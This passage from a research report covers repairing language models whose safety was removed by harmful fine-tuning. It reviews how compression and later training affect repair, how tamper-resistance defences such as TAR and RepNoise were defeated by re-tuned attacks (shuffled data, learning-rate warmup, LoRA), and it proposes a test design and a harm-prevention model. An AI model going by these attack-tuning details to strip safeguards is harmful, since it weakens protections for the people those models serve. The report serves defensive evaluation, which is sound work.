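A defender who tested such a model only with general questions would underestimate the remaining harm. *Conditional misalignment* describes a similar problem, although no one had trained these merged models to behave better.

### Compression before repair

Quantisation may be the most common change. Tan and colleagues describe it as an almost inevitable step before deployment, and most people who repackage uncensored models quantise them. A defender may therefore receive an attacked model only in compressed form.

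Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which rounds them and can erase small differences. If safety training changed a weight from 0.132 to 0.141, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.05, both values become 0.15 and the change is lost. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites several studies in which quantisation weakened safety. In one, models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that an unlearning method had supposedly removed. In another, weaknesses appeared only after compression to 4 bits.

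Rounding might erase part of an attack in the same way, but a defender cannot rely on it. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had acquired a harmless preference for pandas during fine-tuning. Two compression methods, HQQ and NF4, preserved 99.8% and 99.4% of the fine-tuning update, but HQQ at 4 bits strengthened the preference while NF4 weakened it. The researchers attribute the difference to how each method arranges its rounding errors.

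Compressing only the fine-tuned model's output layer to 3 bits reduced its preference for pandas from 53–56% to 41–42%, even though fine-tuning had not changed that layer. The original model's preference stayed at about 17% under the same compression. If harmful behaviour responds similarly, two compressed copies of one attacked model could differ in how harmful they are, even though both retain nearly all of the attack. This needs direct testing, because a preference for pandas is a much simpler behaviour than compliance with harmful requests.

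### Recovery in image models

The closest thing to a general test of recovery after later fine-tuning comes from image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied models modified to avoid producing sexual, violent or otherwise harmful pictures. They fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes, then applied each model's original safety method again. Models recovered 86% of their original safety level with the RECE method, 81% with ESD and 60% with FMN.

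The three methods had the same ranking for robustness, which measures how well safety withstands fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues suggest that methods which build safety more deeply into a model also make it easier to restore. But three methods are very few, and their formula for robustness raises a problem:

robustness = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(increase in harmfulness))

The formula gives 0.5 if harmfulness does not change. RECE scored 0.980 and ESD 0.684, which would mean fine-tuning had made both slightly safer and left no damage to repair. Only FMN, at 0.149, would have become more harmful. Either the researchers calculated the scores differently, or the recovery percentages measure something other than the reversal of damage, so the percentages are not comparable with the recovery fractions for language models.

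The study is more informative about how fine-tuning intensity affects the loss of safety. Robustness fell gradually as the learning rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Higher-rank LoRA updates also did more damage. With a method called SPM, robustness fell from 0.742 at rank 4 to 0.398 at rank 16. The content of the data mattered too. Another method, ESD, scored 0.684 after fine-tuning on ordinary English captions but averaged 0.291 after fine-tuning on captions in four other languages.

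Alam and colleagues call their recovery results preliminary and ask for future work to measure how recovery varies with the intensity of fine-tuning, the number of repair steps and the computing budget. Such measurements for language models would show whether repair gets gradually harder as other people keep training the model, or works well up to some point and then fails.

### How later changes could affect each type of repair

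Until someone runs those experiments, we can only infer how delay affects particular repair methods. Training on safe examples is probably the least sensitive to later changes, because it starts from whatever weights the defender has and does not require isolating the attack's effects from other changes. It may need more examples if later training has eroded what was left of the original safety training.

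Weight edits that compare the model with its original are more exposed. If A is the attack's update and B is everything that later users added, the defender can calculate only the sum:

W_current − W_original = A + B

The invented attack described earlier had three patterns, with strengths of 36, 18 and 9, and removing the top two eliminated 95% of its energy. If the matrix is larger and a later owner's fine-tuning adds a separate pattern with a strength of 50, the top two patterns become the owner's pattern and the strongest part of the attack. Removing them deletes what the model learned for the owner's task and leaves 24% of the attack's energy in place, instead of 5%. The defender could remove more patterns, but would have to test the model to find out how many.

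The defender may be able to avoid this problem if a copy of the attacked model from before the later changes is still available. They could then calculate A by itself and subtract it from the current weights, leaving the original model plus B. This requires a reliable record of the model's ancestry, which many companies lack. Subtracting A could also damage the later owner's work, because their training started from the attacked weights and may depend on some of the attack's changes.

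## How to test repair under realistic delays

To measure how delay affects repair, researchers would have to attack a model, change it in the ways that public models change, and then repair it. The best guidance for such an experiment comes from tests of defences that developers build into a model before release. Over several years, researchers have found ways those tests can give misleading results, and many of the same mistakes are possible in tests of repair.

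### What an immediate repair measures

When nothing happens between the attack and the repair, any change in the ASR comes from the repair. This setup is good for comparing two repair methods, because both can start from identical weights.

Immediate repair is also realistic for a fine-tuning service like the one in *Safety at One Shot*, which can repair a model before the customer sends the first request.

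Zhang and colleagues also repair each model immediately after the attack, although their defender is a company vetting third-party models. Such a company may act as soon as it downloads a model, but by then the attack may be months old. A hosting platform can face a similar delay if it learns about a model only after someone complains. For these defenders, an immediate test measures how well the repair would have worked on the day of the attack.

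That result could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, since later training can either obscure the attack or undo part of it.

### When one run is not enough

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two defences meant to survive harmful fine-tuning. One, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful requests resembles random noise. Its developers had reported that a defended Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

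The developers' code presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, with the same model and settings. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

The other defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks to stop it from relearning dangerous knowledge. The defended model scored about 25% on a four-choice biology test, about what guessing would give. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

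The developers' figures were all within the range of the new results, so the developers had not misreported them. A single run can miss an attack that often works. If an attack succeeds one time in five, the chance of missing it is 80% with one run, 33% with five runs (0.8⁵), and 11% with ten.

Small changes in the training settings also mattered. One of the original attacks on TAR raised the learning rate to its full value over 30 steps and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues raised it over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it, which made the attack much more reliable. The defended model had very large gradients at the start of training, which disrupted the original attack, and the slower increase avoided this. A repaired model might likewise seem to resist a re-attack only because the re-attack was badly tuned.

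The prompt format could also make a model seem to know less than it does. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the standard form of the biology test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and took the answers from its full responses.

They also criticized averaging results across attacks. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the mean result. Only two of the attacks used LoRA, which largely defeated the defence. An attacker would choose the method that works, so the average made the defence look safer than it was.

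### Searching for the most damaging attack

Hossain and colleagues made the search for a successful attack part of their benchmark, TamperBench. They tried 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of the 21 models and nine attacks, for a total of 7,560 trials. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, counting only trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its general knowledge.

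They also showed that a weak attack can make a defence look much more effective than it is. In one experiment, the attacker could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned against this attack, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, Booster and the other defence in the experiment left every model's harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

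A low harmfulness score can also mean that a model is not very capable. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing. Researchers who test repairs on small models to save money could mistake this weakness for safety.

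### Measuring the whole course of an attack

An attacker who fails can also keep training. *A Few Steps Further* tested this with six defences on four models. The researchers trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 checkpoints in each run and gave the undefended models the same training.

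All 72 runs made the model more harmful. The average increase on the StrongREJECT scale was 0.372, but individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some defences still had a large effect. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had almost no effect. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

The clearest exception was the Zephyr model with a defence called VAA, which never scored above 0.069. But the defended model was much less capable than undefended Zephyr even before the attack, averaging 42.5% accuracy compared with 66.4%. The study ran each combination of model, defence and learning rate only once, so it can't show how much chance contributed to the results.

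The researchers planned the learning rate for a run of 3,375 steps and raised it gradually over the first 337. A checkpoint from step 104 was therefore saved while the rate was still rising, and an attacker who planned to stop after 104 steps could probably do more damage. To compare repairs after small and large attacks, researchers should run a separate attack of each size instead of saving checkpoints from one long run.

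Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, turn the course of an attack into a single score. They measure a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful training and calculate

resistance at step t = safety at step t × capability at step t

Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on a test of hazardous biology, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under the resistance curve, evidently divided by the length of the run, since the published scores are all below 1.

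Suppose two models both start with a safety of 0.7 and finish at 0.3, while their capability stays at 0.6. One remains safe until step 400, and the other falls to 0.3 by step 100. They would score the same on a test at the end, but their scores over the whole run would be about 0.40 and 0.20.

A Llama 3 model defended with TAR came last of 11, with an overall score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was very high, at 0.917, because it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. Its average capability was only 0.144, and the overall score multiplies safety by capability, which kept the model from ranking as the most resistant.

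Small differences between scores may not be meaningful. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended model from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 series scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples in each training step shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that difference. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during training, which is another reason not to rely on one checkpoint.

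### What carries over to repair

None of these studies repaired a model, so their failure rates do not measure how often repairs fail. But a repair experiment can go wrong in the same ways if it uses only one run, one prompt format or one weak attack. Repeated runs, utility limits and untreated controls are just as useful for testing repair.

A developer has to finish a defence before release, and the attacker can then train for as long as it takes to defeat it. By contrast, a company repairing a downloaded model acts after the attack, so it can test the result, train for longer or decide not to use the model. A repair that fails with 10 safe examples may work with 100, so researchers should test several repair budgets before concluding that a method fails.

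The lessons about resisting further training apply in full only if the company publishes the repaired weights, because an attacker can then respond again.

A test of repair should also search for the attack that leaves a model most harmful after repair, whereas TamperBench searches for the one that makes it most harmful before any repair. An attack that spreads its changes over many directions in the weights may do no more immediate damage than an ordinary one but be much harder to undo.

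Whether to measure typical or worst-case results depends on the expected cause of the damage. Qi and colleagues distinguish between protecting ordinary users from accidental loss of safety and stopping a determined attacker. A company that mainly receives models damaged by careless fine-tuning needs to know how often repair fails in typical cases, while one that expects deliberate attacks needs to know whether any practical attack survives the repair.

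### A design for testing delayed repair

The following design combines ideas from these studies and the published repair experiments. No one appears to have run it, and the levels in the table are suggestions.

| What varies | Suggested levels | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack dose | 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples | Is a more heavily attacked model harder to repair? |
| Intervening training | None, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless examples | Does later use of the model make repair harder? |
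| Repair budget | 0, 1, 10 or 100 safe examples | How much repair does each model need? |
| Random seed | Five per combination | How much do the results depend on chance? |

Testing all 48 combinations of dose, intervening training and repair budget with five seeds each would give 240 results for one model and one repair method. This would take 235 training runs: 15 attacks, 40 rounds of intervening training and 180 repairs. TamperBench used 360 trials per model, so a well-equipped research group could run the main part of the experiment.

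Elapsed time does not need its own row, because storing a model does not change it. Researchers could add other changes before the repair, such as compression, merging or a second attack with different data. For a repair that edits the weights, the budget could be the number of directions removed instead of the number of safe examples.

Varying the budget matters because existing results, such as those of Guo and colleagues, often give an amount of safe data that was enough, but not the smallest amount that would have worked. With several budgets, researchers could calculate

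delay cost = safe examples needed after the delay ÷ safe examples needed immediately

If repairing a model takes 10 safe examples straight after the attack and 40 after someone else has fine-tuned it, the ratio of delayed to immediate repair data is 4. A ratio close to 1 at every dose of harmful fine-tuning would mean that immediate tests are a good guide to delayed repair. The attack success rate soon reaches its ceiling as the dose grows, so researchers should also record how much each attack changed the weights and reduced utility.

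Every repaired model needs an unrepaired control that went through the same attack and intervening training. Suppose the original model's attack success rate was 5%, the attack raised it to 90%, later harmless training lowered it to 50%, and repair lowered it to 30%. The recovery fraction is 60 ÷ 85, or 0.71, when measured against the model straight after the attack, but 20 ÷ 45, or 0.44, when measured against the unrepaired control. The first figure is higher because it includes the drop from 90% to 50%, which is two-thirds of the apparent recovery and happened before repair began.

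The models with an attack dose of zero are also controls, which show whether later training alone makes a model less safe and whether repair harms a model that nobody attacked. Another control should receive harmless questions and answers instead of the safe examples. These answers should be as long as the refusals, because differences in length can make a repair look faster or more durable than it is.

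One team should attack the models and another should repair them. The repair team should have only the information a real defender would have. For example, a team acting as a company that vets downloaded models would get the weights but not the attack data, the amount of harmful fine-tuning or the model's training history. The repair team should choose its settings on one set of attacked models and then apply them unchanged to another set. Otherwise it could tune the repair to the attacks meant to test it.

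The harmful requests used in the test must be new to the model. Zhang and colleagues removed any question too close in meaning to one in their training data. A stricter test would also leave whole subjects out of the repair data, use several chat templates, and include a hidden trigger that only the attacking team knows.

Researchers should measure refusals and unsafe answers separately. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, or about 11%. In 92% of these cases, a safety classifier rated the response safe even though it contained no recognizable refusal. Such a response might be a warning or an evasive answer. Researchers who count every response without a refusal as harmful will underestimate a repair that produces these safe responses.

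**Utility.** TamperBench's limit of a 10% loss is a reasonable starting point, but one general-knowledge test is informative but not enough. When a model lost at least 10% on that test, it also lost at least 10% on other tests of ability in 79% to 89% of cases. Testing should also include harmless questions close to the harmful subject. Qi and colleagues found that a TAR model meant to lack knowledge of biological weapons often gave nonsensical answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?"

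The last stage, **re-attack**, is to fine-tune the repaired models again, some on harmful data and some on harmless data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows why both are needed. The researchers fine-tuned models to make them safer, then trained them on another 400 conversations. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on StrongREJECT. Training on harmless conversations alone also removed the added safety.

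The original model should go through the same re-attack for comparison. The researchers should measure the ASR at regular intervals and continue the re-attack until doubling the training no longer raises it. They could then compare how many examples each model needed to reach an ASR of, say, 50%. At least one attack and one re-attack should be adaptive. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* lists this as the first of its five checks.

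A smaller laboratory could start by fine-tuning models on either 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, then repairing them either immediately or after further training on 10,000 harmless examples. These four conditions would be enough to show whether the later training makes repair harder, and whether the effect is larger after a larger attack.

### How a perfect repair can prevent little harm

Even this experiment would measure only the safety of the repaired copy. The harm a repair prevents also depends on how early it comes and how many people use the repaired copy instead of an unrepaired one.

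As an example with invented numbers, suppose people send 10,000 harmful requests a month to copies of an attacked model, which answers 90% of them. Without a repair, it would give 108,000 harmful answers in a year. After six months, a defender publishes a repaired version that answers only 5%, as the original model did, so the recovery fraction is 1. But only 20% of the harmful requests go to the repaired version from then on.

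| Source of harmful answers | Calculation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| All copies before the repair | 6 months × 10,000 × 90% | 54,000 |
| Unrepaired copies after the repair | 6 months × 8,000 × 90% | 43,200 |
| Repaired copies | 6 months × 2,000 × 5% | 600 |
| Total | | 97,800 |

The perfect repair has prevented 10,200 harmful answers, or 9.4% of the total. More generally,

share of harm prevented = share of requests reaching repaired copies × share of the period remaining × (1 − repaired ASR ÷ attacked ASR)

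In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.944, or 0.094. The quality of the repair affects only the last factor, which was already close to its maximum. In the next table, the other two vary as well.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Recovery fraction | Repair begins | Requests reaching repaired copies | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning provider repairs before first use | 1 | Immediately | 100% | 94% |
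| Company repairs the only copy in use | 1 | After 6 months | 100% | 47% |
| Developer publishes a repaired version | 1 | After 6 months | 20% | 9% |
| Developer publishes a weaker repair sooner | 0.71 | After 1 month | 50% | 31% |

The weaker repair leaves an ASR of 30%, six times that of the perfect repair. But it prevents more than three times as much harm as the perfect repair that the developer published after six months, because it came earlier and reached more of the harmful use. A defender choosing between perfecting a repair and releasing it sooner should therefore consider both how much the repair lowers ASR and how much of the harmful use it reaches.

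Even the 9% is probably too high. The people most likely to send harmful requests have the least reason to switch to a safer version, so half of all users might adopt it while only a few per cent of the harmful requests reach it. Users can also resend refused requests to an unrepaired copy. In the first example, the repaired copies refuse 11,400 requests. If users resend half of these, they get another 5,130 harmful answers, and the share of harm prevented falls from 9.4% to 4.7%.

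The calculation also treats every harmful answer as equally serious and assumes that demand stays constant. If people use a new model mostly in its first few weeks, a repair after six months will prevent even fewer harmful answers. If one answer could contribute to a catastrophe, the total number of harmful answers is a poor measure of the danger.

For public models, the invented numbers are hard to replace with real ones because, as Casper and colleagues note, nobody can monitor the copies centrally. Download counts do not show how many copies people still use or what they use them for. A fine-tuning provider or a company running its own copy is better placed because it can count the requests it received before and after the repair.
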